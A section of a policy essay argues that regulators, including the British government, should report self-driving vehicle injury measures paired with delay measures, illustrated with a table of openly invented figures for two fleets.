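
### Pairing injuries with delay

A company can improve almost any injury figure by making its cars drive more slowly, hesitate more or accept fewer trips, and almost any delay figure by making them bolder. A regulator should therefore ask for both kinds of figure together. The British government must report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform and has not yet chosen its measures, so it could pair injury and delay measures from the start.

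The table gives six pairs, with invented figures for two fleets. All are per million trips, except the extra journey time, which is an average per trip, and the refusals, which are per million requests:

| Injury or danger | Car A | Car B | Delay or obstruction | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 4 | 4 | Extra journey time compared with a careful driver | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
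| Crashes that injure a pedestrian or cyclist | 2 | 0 | Delay to other traffic | 50,000 minutes | 400,000 minutes |
| Injury crashes in which someone hits the car from behind | 1 | 3 | Time stopped in a traffic lane without good reason | 500 minutes | 9,000 minutes |
| Passengers hurt without a collision | 1 | 15 | Needless hard stops | 100 | 2,000 |
| Entries into closed lanes and illegal passes of school buses | 3 | 0 | Time spent blocking emergency vehicles | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
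| Crashes with a serious injury | 0.3 | 0.3 | Ride requests refused | 5,000 | 60,000 |

Each pair matches a danger with the delay a company might cause by reducing it. Refused trips belong with serious injuries because a company can avoid the most dangerous roads by refusing trips that need them. Cases of cars entering closed lanes or passing school buses belong with blocked emergency vehicles because a car that is too reluctant to obstruct people may drive on when it should wait, as Waymo's did at school buses.

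The two fleets have the same number of injury crashes, so they would look equally safe in a comparison like Waymo's. But half of Car A's injury crashes involve pedestrians or cyclists, while most of Car B's happen when someone hits it from behind. Car B's braking also injures 15 passengers, who don't appear in the crash figures.

At the official US value of time, Car B's extra delay to passengers and other traffic costs about $1.2 million per million trips. That is less than a tenth of the value of one statistical life, so Car A's speed does little to justify hitting pedestrians. The 30 minutes that Car B spends blocking emergency vehicles may do the most harm. If two of those minutes delayed an ambulance on its way to someone in cardiac arrest, the expected loss would be at least about $2 million, more than the cost of all the other delay.

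Neither car is simply cautious or bold. Car A needs to slow down around pedestrians and cyclists and stop for closed lanes and school buses, even if this delays its passengers a little. Car B's engineers should start by removing its needless hard stops, which would spare its passengers and the drivers behind and also save time.
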